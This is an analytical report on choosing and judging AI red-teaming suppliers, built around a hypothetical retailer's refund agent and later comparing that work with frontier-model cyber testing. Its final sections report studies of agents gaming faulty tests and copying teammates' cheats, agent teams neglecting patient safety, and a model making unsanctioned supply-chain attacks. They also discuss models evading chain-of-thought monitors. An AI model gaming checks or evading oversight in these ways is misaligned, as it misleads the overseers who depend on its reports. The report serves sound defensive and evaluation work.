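Microsoft has since put more effort into finding people with expertise its own staff lack. Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, announced an External Red Team Alliance in July. Microsoft has given money without conditions to 18 university labs on six continents, and is building a network of outside specialists in particular languages, regions and kinds of attack. Microsoft says no single internal team can fully replicate this expertise. The announcement doesn't mention OWASP or ATLAS, but it is more about who does the testing than how they label it.

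Suppliers also use the guides to agree a scope with clients. HiddenLayer, a security vendor that contributes to OWASP's work, uses the Top 10 as a list of what to test and the 2025 guide as the method. Its testers keep a playbook that links each objective to techniques that might achieve it. For the retailer, the entry for a forbidden refund might list a hostile email, a false memory and a refund split into three, which a new tester could use as a starting point.

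Milliman, a consulting firm, published a rare customer's account of a red-team test. DeepKeep, a security company, attacked an agent Milliman had built, and Milliman used OWASP's agentic Top 10 to explain the main ways such an agent can fail. The test showed that attackers could get past even a guardrail built with good intentions.

Snyk's article on applying the CSA guide is closer to marketing. It goes through the twelve categories and the four phases, then introduces Snyk's own tool, which writes hostile prompts automatically. Some of the tests it describes require other tools. To test control hijacking, for example, it has testers use ordinary web-testing software to send commands straight to the agent's control interface. The article shows that Snyk knows the guide, but it gives no results for any of the twelve categories, so readers can't tell how much of the guide Snyk's tool can carry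 out.

Cunningham and Dotter thank five banks, including Citigroup and Lloyds, among the companies that helped expand ATLAS through MITRE's Secure AI project. A bank that contributes attacks to ATLAS has a good reason to use it, but the list of participants doesn't show that any of them uses ATLAS to test its own chatbots.

Companies can also use the labels to answer auditors, who usually want evidence arranged under the headings of a law or standard. OWASP has published a crosswalk, announced in September, that links its AI guidance to established security, risk and compliance frameworks. Promptfoo can arrange scan results under OWASP's lists, ATLAS, the EU's AI Act, the GDPR and the ISO 42001 standard. A security questionnaire from GLACIS, another vendor, matches "AI red teaming" to ATLAS, and defences against prompt injection to the first entry on OWASP's list. The two vendors' materials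 show what vendors expect auditors to ask for, which may differ from what an auditor will accept.

### How many companies use them

Nobody seems to have measured well how companies use the guides. OWASP reported that people downloaded the 2026 Top 10 more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, which shows interest but not whether companies use it.

In a poll on Gartner's *OWASP top 10 for LLMs* page, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a US government guide, has 50% of the votes, CSA's MAESTRO has 20%, and OWASP's AI security guide, ATLAS and a Google framework have 10% each. The page doesn't show how many people voted. Since every share is a multiple of ten, there may have been only ten voters, in which case one more vote for ATLAS would have raised its share to about 18%.

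Larger surveys don't measure how many companies red-team their AI. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), 61% of security practitioners said they use AI in red-team work, up from 33% a year earlier. This figure refers to testers who use AI as a tool, perhaps to attack an ordinary web server, though a salesperson could easily quote it as evidence that most companies red-team their AI.

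According to Sutherland (2025), 33% of the security leaders and practitioners who responded to a 2025 survey by Cobalt, a firm that sells penetration tests, don't regularly assess the security of their language-model applications. That figure is more than a year old and doesn't show which guide, if any, the others follow. There is little evidence on how many people in the industry follow OWASP's guide, though a supplier that calls it "the industry standard" may be right that they know it.

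### What "OWASP coverage" establishes

If a supplier claims to cover the OWASP Top 10, the retailer can conclude that the supplier has at least one test labelled for each of the ten risks. But the test under a given label may have little to do with the attack the retailer is worried about.

Promptfoo, for example, publishes its settings for the OWASP list. One line selects tests for all ten risks and produces a report card. For data and model poisoning, Promptfoo tests for harmful content, made-up facts and overreliance, which here means accepting a user's false assumptions. The company acknowledges that it can't directly prevent the poisoning of training data and looks for the effects instead. None of the three tests plants a document, so the retailer's agent could pass them all and still repeat the false refund rule from a supplier's product sheet.

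Promptfoo has a feature that writes poisoned documents, but it lists the feature under vector and embedding weaknesses, and the user has to add the documents to the document store. A buyer who sees a pass beside "poisoning" should therefore ask whether anyone added them.

The meaning of a label also depends on the edition. Promptfoo's page follows the 2025 list, on which LLM04 is data and model poisoning, but the fourth entry on the 2026 list is supply chain. Two suppliers that report "no findings under LLM04" may therefore have tested for different things.

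Even an honest claim of complete coverage can mean less than it seems to. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes a test that combined three Promptfoo plugins, aiming for "complete test coverage" of an application's access control. The plugins check whether users can perform actions they shouldn't, open records that aren't theirs, or exceed their role. They are a sensible choice and together cover the main kinds of access flaw.

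They may not cover every case, though. Suppose the retailer has three kinds of user (shoppers, clerks and managers), three tools, and orders that either belong to the user or don't. That makes 18 combinations. If each of the three plugins makes ten attempts, a number Promptfoo uses in an example, there are 30 attempts in total, or fewer than two per combination even if the software spreads them evenly. A short script that sends requests directly to the tools could check all 18 in a minute.

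The retailer should therefore ask four things about any claim of coverage:

- How many attempts did each label get, and how many of them were different messages? A thousand copies of one email test one idea.
- Did the testers change an attack after it failed, or did they move on to the next prompt on a list?
- Did they attack the model alone or the whole application, including its tools?
- Did they judge success from records such as the ledger, or from another model's opinion of the reply?

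### What OWASP tells buyers to look for

OWASP says that its vendor criteria help buyers to tell meaningful tests from superficial ones that only try jailbreaks.

OWASP divides the systems under test into simple and advanced. According to Help Net Security, simple systems are chatbots, office assistants and applications that answer from stored documents. A provider that tests them should be able to hold long hostile conversations, pose as different kinds of user, interfere with document retrieval and repeat an attack many times. Advanced systems are agents that call tools, connect through MCP or work with other agents. Their testers also need to attack memory across several sessions and check whether an ordinary user's agent can trigger an administrator's tool.

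usd AG (2026), in *How to Choose the Right Partner*, finds this division too broad. The German security firm points out that a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data, connect to internal systems or trigger business actions. It sells penetration tests that begin with a threat model, so it benefits from this argument, but the retailer's agent supports it. A manager would probably describe the agent as a customer-service chatbot, which puts it in the simple group, although its refund tool and memory put it in the advanced one. A supplier that prices the job from the manager's description may never test the refunds. The retailer should list the agent's tools in its tender and leave the category out.

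OWASP also lists green and red flags for buyers judging a supplier. Good suppliers find new problems with tests written for the client, can reproduce a long attack, explain how a technical failure would harm the business, and have a person verify severe findings. Bad ones present a stock collection of jailbreaks as original work, promise one-click testing or complete coverage, or examine only the model's text output.

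Some of these signs are easy to spot, such as the words "complete coverage" in a brochure, but few procurement officers could recognise a stock jailbreak. The retailer could ask each bidder to explain how it would attack this particular agent. A bidder that responds by asking who can upload product sheets has probably understood the system.

OWASP tells buyers to reject a score if the supplier won't explain how it calculates severity or how someone else could reproduce the result. For simple systems, it suggests measuring the jailbreak success rate, how often attacks get past the guardrails, how often the model makes things up, and how serious the leaks are. For agents, it adds the rate of unsafe tool calls and how often one agent contaminates another. Engineers can't tell what to fix from a security score of 82, but they can if they know that an agent looks up the wrong order in two sessions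 out of a hundred.

The remaining criteria concern how a supplier works. It should run destructive tool calls in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can do no damage, and keep logs that let someone replay an attack step by step. Its tests should fit into the client's build pipeline. It should also say how long it keeps the client's data, who can see it, and whether any of it goes to an outside model provider. The last point is easy to overlook, but a supplier that uses a rented model to grade replies may send the model's provider the client's system prompt and every working attack.

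usd also complains that OWASP gives automated tools too much prominence and says too little about the web pages, mobile apps and servers around the model. The retailer's scope already includes the whole staging copy, so it can correct for the second problem by putting that scope in the tender.

### A tender for the retailer's agent

The retailer needs only a short document, with its one-page scope attached and eight points for each bidder to answer. The last column lists warning signs.

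| Topic | What the retailer asks for | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Attacks through the chat window, the inbox and the upload page, plus direct requests to the three tools | "We only need the model's web address" |
| Method | Conversations of at least ten turns, emails that change after each failure, and a memory test over two days | A list of prompts that the bidder wrote before it saw the agent |
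| Amount | Attempts planned for each attack path, the number of different messages, and the names and days of the people involved | A single total for the whole test |
| Judging | Success read from the dummy ledger and the made-up phrases; a person confirms every High or Critical finding | "Our model grades the replies" |
| Reproducibility | Full logs with the model version and settings, and a live replay of the three worst findings | A score with no explanation |
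| Containment | No connections outside the staging network, and a way to stop all tools at once | "Our agents know what is in scope" |
| Data | A list of everyone who receives prompts or replies, and deletion 30 days after the retest | "We keep data to improve our service" |
| Interests | Any product the bidder sells that its report might recommend, and any part it played in writing the guides it cites | No answer |

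OWASP and ATLAS labels don't need their own row. The retailer can ask for them in the report, with the edition or release, so that its auditor can find results. Giving points for the number of labels would encourage bidders to run one quick test for each.

Suppose two bids arrive. The first comes from a company that sells an automated platform, and the second from a small firm of testers.

| | Platform company | Testing firm |
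|---|---|---|
| Price | $15,000 for a year of unlimited scans | $48,000 for one engagement and a retest |
| Coverage claim | "100% of OWASP and MITRE ATLAS" | None; adds labels to its findings afterwards |
| Attempts | 20,000 prompts per scan | 1,500 automated emails, and two people for ten days |
| Target | The model with the retailer's system prompt | The whole staging copy, including tools and memory |
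| Adaptation | Rewrites a prompt up to five times | Testers read the logs and change the attack |
| Judging | A second model; human review costs extra | Ledger and made-up phrases; a person checks every finding |
| Languages | 30 | English only |
| Data | Keeps prompts for a year; an outside model provider grades the replies | Deletes everything 30 days after the retest |
| Afterwards | A new scan whenever the retailer wants one | Scripts that the retailer can run in its own pipeline |

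The platform company offers more than thirteen times as many attempts for less than a third of the price, but its prompts never pass through the inbox, the document store or the refund tool. After 20,000 prompts, the retailer still wouldn't know whether a stranger can get a customer's address by email, or whether the agent will refund the same kettle twice. The scan would mainly test how the model responds to hostile chat messages, which matters less here than any of the three objectives in the scope.

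The testing firm has weaknesses too. The scope requires Spanish, so the firm must add a Spanish-speaking tester or lose the contract. Its 1,500 emails are also too few to rule out a successful attack. If they all followed one attack path and failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, and at that rate a stranger who sent 1,000 emails would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. The firm's direct requests to the order tool are therefore more useful than its emails, and the retailer should make sure the contract includes them.

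The retailer should probably hire the testing firm if the firm can test in Spanish. The retailer can run one of the free tools itself for broad scans after each model update. If its agent only answered questions from public product pages, the platform would be the better buy, because the agent would have no access to refunds or private orders and a yearly engagement would cost more than most of the likely damage.

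A paid trial would be more reliable than either brochure. The retailer could plant three flaws in a spare copy of the agent and give each bidder one day to find them: an order tool that doesn't check who owns the order, last year's returns policy in the document store, and a way to make exchanges without the manager's approval. Three flaws are too few to show which of two good firms is better, but a bidder that can't reach the tools will miss at least two of them. The retailer should keep the flaws secret and change them before reusing the trial.

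### Vendors that help to write the guides

Buyers who turn to OWASP for neutral advice are partly getting advice from sellers, because security companies sponsor the project and their employees help write its documents. Some of these documents explain why companies need the kinds of products those security companies sell.

OWASP's solutions landscapes list products by the problem they address. In April, OWASP published its first landscape for red teaming, *AI Security Solutions Landscape For AI and Agentic Red Teaming Q2 2026*. Within days, in *Three Landscapes, One Security Shift*, Modalavalasa (2026) called it the most important new document of the quarter. He contributes to OWASP's project and works for Straiker, which sponsors the project and sells automated attack testing for AI agents. He argues that agents change so often that a quarterly test examines a version that no longer exists.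 He then notes that Straiker appears in all three of that quarter's landscapes, describes its products and invites readers to talk to its sales team.

His technical point is sound, because a courier's tool can change between two tests without anyone at the retailer touching the code. But Straiker sells continuous testing, and a retailer that changes its agent twice a year may need only two engagements and a nightly test script.

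Lasso is in a similar position. It told OWASP that it was proud to sponsor and contribute to the Top 10 project. Two weeks after Modalavalasa's article, Lasso's Dror (2026) used the same landscape in *The OWASP AI Red Teaming Landscape* to argue that securing AI requires "a new security stack".

OWASP doesn't test the products it lists. Companies submit entries for their own products, and OWASP checks them for accuracy and rejects any that mention competitors. This keeps out the crudest advertising, but a listing still shows little more than that the product exists and roughly fits the category. Vendors can make a listing sound like more than that. Promptfoo, for example, tells readers that OWASP has listed it as a security solution. The OWASP AI Exchange is more careful with its own list of testing tools, and says that each tool covers only some of the threats.

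In March, OWASP (2026) named five former sponsors that larger firms had bought, including Lakera and Prompt Security, and said the purchases underscored the role of its frameworks in shaping the market. Fujitsu, a new sponsor, said in the same announcement that it uses OWASP's mappings to develop its own scanners and contributes to the guidelines. A company in that position can help define a risk, sell a scanner for it and then report that the scanner covers OWASP's definition.

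None of this shows that a sponsor has bought a recommendation. Sponsors' influence is more likely to appear in what a guide emphasises, though that is also hard to establish. usd's complaint about automated tools is consistent with such influence, since many sponsors sell them, but usd sells testing by people and would probably make the same complaint anyway.

There are also good reasons to have vendors help write the guides. Their staff attack AI systems every week, and a guide written only by people with nothing to sell might come out much later and miss many attacks. OWASP's documents are free largely because companies pay for the time spent writing them.

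OWASP says that sponsorship doesn't affect its governance, and it also has several other safeguards. It says that it publishes major decisions and lists contributors and reviewers in the documents they worked on. A two-thirds vote can remove an initiative's leader. OWASP's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) tells all participants to declare real or apparent conflicts and withdraw from the related discussions and decisions.

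If OWASP applied that last rule literally, much of the AI project's writing might stop, because an engineer at a red-teaming company has an apparent conflict of interest in almost any chapter on red teaming. The detailed procedure is narrower, covering directors, senior officers, employees and members of certain committees who have a financial interest in a company that does business with OWASP. It was plainly written for contracts, and it doesn't cover a volunteer who drafts a chapter praising the kind of tool her employer sells. The AI project's governance rules don't address this case either.

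The retailer can check in five minutes whether each bidder's name is in the guide's list of contributors. A listing is a mildly good sign that the bidder knows the subject, but the retailer should then be more sceptical if the bidder cites that guide as independent support for its product. The retailer can also show the tender to someone with nothing to sell, such as a security engineer at another retailer.

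### Checklists and security theatre

Some critics think AI red teaming has a more fundamental problem than suppliers' marketing. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red teaming began as a way to question a plan before anyone carried it out, and that AI companies have reduced it to looking for flaws in finished models. They warn that it becomes "performative" unless someone ranks the findings, fixes them and checks the fixes.

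Their criticism applies to the retailer. Every test so far has been based on the assumption that a language model should be able to issue refunds. A red team in the older sense might have asked in the first planning meeting why the shop didn't use a web form that checks the order number and the date. Customers couldn't discuss products with the form, but they also couldn't persuade it to issue a refund they weren't owed. No entry in the Top 10 or ATLAS would lead a tester to that question, because both start with the AI system already in place.

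For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who red-team AI or do closely related work, and found that resistance and inertia inside organisations made red teaming less effective. Drawing on earlier research about organisations, they argue that when results are hard to judge, people put their effort into the procedure, and red teaming may become a formality. AI red teaming results are hard to judge because a clean report could mean that the agent is safe or that the testers were poor, and a director can't tell which from the report's length. The study's sample is small, and more than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience.

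A SANS survey offers at most weak support for this. Half of the security leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risks, but only 36% of practitioners did. Bromiley concludes that a programme governs little if workers don't know about it. But judging by the percentages, only about forty leaders took part, so chance could explain much of the gap.

The best reply to the critics is that testing without a shared list can be worse. CSET observes that red-teaming practices vary widely and few standards exist. Without common terms, one supplier's "context attack" may be another's "data manipulation", and a client can't tell whether this year's testers repeated last year's work. A list also protects the client from a tester who spends ten days on a favourite technique. Among the critics, Majumdar and colleagues accept that frameworks such as ATT&CK can structure and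 automate much of what people now call AI red teaming, but they object to testing that stops there.

Shared terms make reports somewhat easier to compare. The retailer can see that both suppliers tried indirect prompt injection, but to learn which tried harder, it still needs the number of attempts, the attack route and the method of judging results. If a supplier provides these details along with its labels, someone else can check the work, which largely answers the charge of security theatre.

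### Do the guides help testers to find more flaws?

No published study seems to have tested whether teams that follow the OWASP, CSA or MITRE guides find more flaws than teams that don't. The reasons to follow the guides are that experienced people wrote them and the advice is mostly sensible.

Research on related questions is somewhat encouraging. Ren and colleagues cite a study by Dominique and colleagues in which prompt templates improved the performance of non-expert red teamers. However, a template gives beginners wording they can send, while many entries in the guides give only a topic. The finding also provides little evidence about professionals.

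In the study *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), penetration testers, who are paid to attack systems, said they use checklists, automatic scans and teamwork to avoid missing things. One said that web tests grow monotonous and that motivation drops after three or four days, which is when a checklist would help most. The testers thought checklists suit narrow fields such as web applications better than varied ones such as internet-connected devices. AI agents are probably more like the devices, since a shop's refund agent and a factory's temperature controller share few parts. If so, a general checklist will help more with common features, such as memory and logins, than with features specific to one company.

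A guide's length may matter too. *Less is More* (2022), which describes an experiment on security checklists for code reviewers, cites a suggestion that users are less likely to read through a long list. A team with ten days may well not read through all 86 groups of tests in CSA's guide.

Researchers could test the red-teaming guides in the same way. That experiment compared reviewers who were told only to look for security problems with others who also had a general checklist or one tailored to the code. For the guides, testers would examine copies of the retailer's agent containing twenty planted flaws. One group would get only the scope, another would also get OWASP's manual, and a third would get a two-page list based on the agent's own tools. The researchers would count the planted flaws each group found and any real ones that nobody had planted. The study would need perhaps sixty testers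 for a few days each. That would be expensive for a university, but the industry that already sells tests based on these guides could easily afford it.

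## How this differs from testing frontier models for severe risks

The retailer's testers check whether someone can misuse its customer-service agent. They don't test what a criminal could do by renting the underlying model directly. Developers and governments do test this for frontier models, the most capable ones of the day. A model that can help someone break into a power company or make a biological weapon could harm people who have never used it. People call both kinds of testing red teaming.

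### A test with the safeguards off

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). The aim was to see whether a model could find and use a route into a company network when nobody had planted one (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) contrasts this with an earlier range, The Last Ones, which imitated a small company with weak defences. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months on the new range, built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and had the UK's National Cyber Security Centre review the design.

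GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, both without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulated company had no security team, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the model's cyber safeguards were off. A real intruder may have a head start too, such as an employee's stolen password, but a real company usually has somebody watching for intrusions. The test is therefore poor evidence of how easily a member of the public could use the product on sale to break into a particular company, but it is good evidence that the model has the ability, which the institute wanted to measure.

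By the same reasoning that gave a bound for 100 failures, 12 successes in 12 runs mean, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is at least about 78% (the twelfth root of 0.05). That bound is loose but good enough for deciding how to guard the model. A bigger weakness is that if the model always beats a cyber range, the results don't show how much harder a network it could handle.

The table compares this kind of work with the retailer's.

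| | Application-security testing | Frontier-risk testing |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The retailer's agent, with its tools, documents and filters | Everything the model can do, in any product |
| People harmed | The retailer and its customers | Society, including people who never use the model |
| Adversary | A stranger with an email account, or a dishonest shopper or supplier | A criminal or a state that uses the model, or the model itself |
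| Access | The chat window and inbox, with logs and the system prompt on some days | Refusals and filters off, with tools and a large computing budget |
| Question | Can someone get a forbidden refund? | How much harm could the model enable? |
| Decision | Add an ownership check to the order tool | Delay the release, restrict it or strengthen the safeguards first |

The model's role also differs, because at the retailer people attack a system that contains a model, while on Zero Energy the model did the attacking.

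The retailer's testers leave the guardrails on because real attackers will face them, but the institute had the safeguards switched off to find out what the model could do. If a model refuses to attack a network, testers can't tell whether it would have succeeded, and someone may later find a jailbreak that gets past the refusal.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

To evaluators, elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. They remove its refusals, give it good tools and a long time to work, and let it try again.

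The AI Security Institute's April results for The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, show how much this can matter. The institute plotted how many steps each model completed against the tokens it had used, up to 100 million for some models. Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. An evaluator who allowed only one attempt would have had about a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and might have reported that no model could complete the attack.

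A failure on a test like this is always ambiguous, because the model may have lacked the ability or the evaluators may have given it too little time or the wrong tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are therefore weaker evidence about its ability than its successors' successes are about theirs. The retailer has a similar problem when 100 hostile emails all fail, but it can avoid this by testing the order tool directly. Evaluators have no equivalent way to find out what a model can't do.

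Evaluators testing frontier models for severe risks can grade tasks by difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluator's report, includes challenges on real software and hardware at four difficulty levels. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was at least double GPT-5.6 Sol's on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any at the top level. A developer can use these results to estimate roughly where a model's ability ends. Passing a test for every item in the OWASP Top 10 wouldn't provide that estimate, even if every test were excellent.

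### Thresholds for severe risk

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, to make decisions based on such results. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The model can find and exploit zero-day flaws (ones defenders don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

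On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached this level. The company tightened security around the model, paused internal work that didn't yet meet the stricter rules, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it.

The "could not rule out" standard reverses the usual burden of proof. The retailer's testers have to show that an attack works before anyone pays for a repair, whereas OpenAI acted because it couldn't show that the ability was absent. A retailer that applied OpenAI's standard to its refund agent would never launch it, but the standard is reasonable when the possible harm is severe and hard to undo.

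According to Constantin, the institute said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. The support seems stronger for the attack on a hardened target than for the zero-day flaws. Zero Energy was one simulated network, whereas the zero-day part of the definition requires many real systems, without specifying how many.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched the model in November, so the release depends on safeguards. OpenAI reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would matter a great deal if an attacker could retry freely. OpenAI also monitors accounts, and the model refuses more requests from those it considers high-risk. A developer that relies on safeguards in this way needs people to attack them, and that part of the work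 is much like the retailer's own jailbreak tests.

The retailer's board could easily misread the word "Critical". In the retailer's report, it describes an address leak that an engineer can fix with an ownership check, while in OpenAI's framework it describes an ability of the model, which no repair to the order tool would change. A shop assistant could be safe even if its model had a Critical cyber rating, or give out every customer's address even if its model were far below that level.

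The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also calls for thresholds. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models and names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

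Developers who sign the code agree to define levels of risk in advance, decide which are acceptable, and proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable. They also agree to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic misuser could, and to guard against sandbagging, which is a model deliberately underperforming during a test. Developers set most of the risk levels themselves, so two companies could reach different decisions about equally capable models. The retailer, which only rents a model, has none of these duties.

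### What OWASP's guides include

The division is less clear in OWASP's documents. Its 2025 guide mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content as a concern that STRIDE, a common method of threat modelling, doesn't cover. The guide also refers to tests for exploit generation and calls for alignment testing. A supplier could cite these passages to claim that following the guide covers severe risks.

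The same words refer to different tests. For weapons, a tester following the guide would normally check whether the chatbot produces content it should refuse, while a frontier evaluator would check whether the answers are correct and would bring a novice closer to a working weapon. If a chatbot confidently gives useless instructions, the retailer has a finding to report, even though the instructions may not help anyone build a weapon. If it accurately answers a long series of innocent-looking questions, the content check may find nothing, but a frontier evaluator might be seriously worried.

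"Alignment" has two meanings as well. OWASP uses it to mean that output fits the organisation's values. For the retailer, this means keeping to the returns policy and being polite to customers. Frontier evaluators also look for models that pursue aims their developers never intended. In September 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

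OWASP's decision to count the model as an adversary doesn't close this gap. Its example is a programmer who asks for help securing an application and receives code with a hidden backdoor. OWASP treats this as an accident and recommends checking the code. That is good advice, but it doesn't test whether a model would deliberately get around its instructions.

The 2025 guide has no capability thresholds and no method for drawing out a model's full ability. The performance thresholds it mentions apply to the metrics of an individual application. The guide's model layer comes closest to frontier testing, but its testers stop once they find a weakness and don't measure the capabilities that weakness exposes.

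The October 2026 manual doesn't seem to change this. OWASP's summary lists ethical testing, reproducible findings, measurable outcomes and links with defensive operations. NeuralTrust's phase-by-phase account of the July draft also mentions a consistent scale for the severity of findings. Neither mentions capability thresholds or elicitation, though summaries this short could leave them out. The eight phases are stronger evidence, because none of them is a decision about whether to release a model.

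A separate OWASP report, *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (27 October 2026), comes closer to capability testing. It compares the success, human effort and cost of two kinds of attack on live targets: those guided by a person and those AI agents carry out on their own. Both reduced the expertise an attacker needed, but neither eliminated it. The autonomous agents were often noisy and repetitive, while attacks guided by a person could be quieter.

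Five weeks later, the UK institute reported that two models had needed no human help on Zero Energy. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the models and targets differed, and OWASP lists guardrails among the factors it examined, whereas the institute tested with them off. A security manager can use OWASP's report to judge which attackers to expect this year, but the report doesn't set a level of ability at which a developer should hold back a model.

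### Where the two kinds of testing meet

Prompt injection is a concern in both kinds of testing. Frontier developers publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and some include results for prompt injection. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, gave attack success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts. Like pass@k, these rates account for repeated attempts, so they suit the retailer better than a single rate. They are only a starting point, because the developer tests with its own tools and hidden instructions, not the retailer's.

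Both kinds of testing also include regression tests. OpenAI checks that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and the retailer replays an old attack before each release. But OpenAI also requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff may use it. The retailer has no such step for the models it rents, because the supplier has already decided to sell a model by the time the retailer can try it.

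The CSA guide's tests of human oversight also have a counterpart in frontier developers' work on loss of control. OpenAI said in August that it monitors every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. It said its monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. If they flag a high-risk action, OpenAI's security response can interrupt it.

The retailer probably can't copy this, because many suppliers hide the full chain of thought from customers. It can instead block a bad refund at the tool, which doesn't require access to the model's reasoning. A frontier developer has a harder problem, because the model might learn to evade the monitor. CSA's tests of a missed alert or a manager's slow response would still be useful, but they aren't enough when the model may be trying not to set off the alert.

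### Failures without an attacker

Two studies from November 2026 found serious failures in teams of AI agents that nobody was attacking from outside. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers running on the same model. The single agent and the team each had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

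The task had two goals, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the safety goal. Even if it treated nobody else, the average would be $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

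The teams generally chose savings more often. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's, by about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. But on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a good result on one team task is weak evidence of how a team will do on another.

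Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Together, these behaviours accounted for about 84% of the gap, but they explained the news results much less well. Another Claude model identified the behaviours from the transcripts, so the 84% figure also depends on that model's accuracy.

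Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and appoint one agent as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the software. All the models were Anthropic's, so the remedy may work less well with other companies' models. The study also uses the single agent's choice as its standard, and a hospital might think that choice was wrong too.

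Suppose the retailer replaces its agent with three agents, one to read the emails, one to check the returns policy and one to request refunds. A customer honestly reports a broken kettle and mentions that she bought it last year. The first agent leaves the date out of its summary, the second finds that the policy covers broken goods, and the third assumes that another agent has checked the deadline. The shop pays a refund that the policy forbids, even though each agent did its own job. The testers could send 200 honest cases through both the old agent and the new team and count the forbidden refunds from each.

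Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it, spreads between agents. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Later, 94% of agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

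An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. The record still showed them a method that worked, even if it was marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents helped more than rejection. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it begins. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. The models varied a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A company's choice of model may therefore matter more for this failure than for prompt injection, though Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model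 did.

At the retailer, several agents might share notes on past refunds. Suppose the refund tool requires a photograph of the damage, and one agent gets a refund approved by attaching the picture from the shop's catalogue. Other agents that read the case may do the same. If the retailer catches the trick, it should remove the case from the shared notes as well as marking it rejected. Testers can plant a case like this and count how many later refunds copy it.

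The application guides partly cover this. OWASP's agentic list includes cascading failures and rogue agents, and CSA has a category for multi-agent attacks. But a tester who starts every path with an attacker would send a forged message and might never run a hundred ordinary cases to see how the agents affect each other. A frontier evaluation of a single agent would miss these effects too. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that operators can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of one agent on the same model.

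### Why a narrow test suits most companies

A company that rents its model, such as a retailer, is unlikely to get a version with the safeguards off. If the retailer learned that the model could attack a hardened network, it could do little except choose another model or limit the agent's tools, and it should limit those anyway. It would make no sense for the retailer to spend five months building a cyber range to test for that ability.

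The retailer's agent also adds little to most kinds of severe risk. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can try the supplier's own product, which has more tools and isn't instructed to talk about returns. OWASP, CSA and MITRE are right to focus on the parts their readers can fix.

The one exception is that someone the supplier has banned could use the same model anonymously through the shop's chat window, because a supplier that watches for dangerous users sees every shopper's message arrive through the retailer's account. The retailer can reduce this risk by limiting the agent to shop business and the length of its conversations, and by giving the supplier a separate code for each shopper if the supplier's software accepts one.

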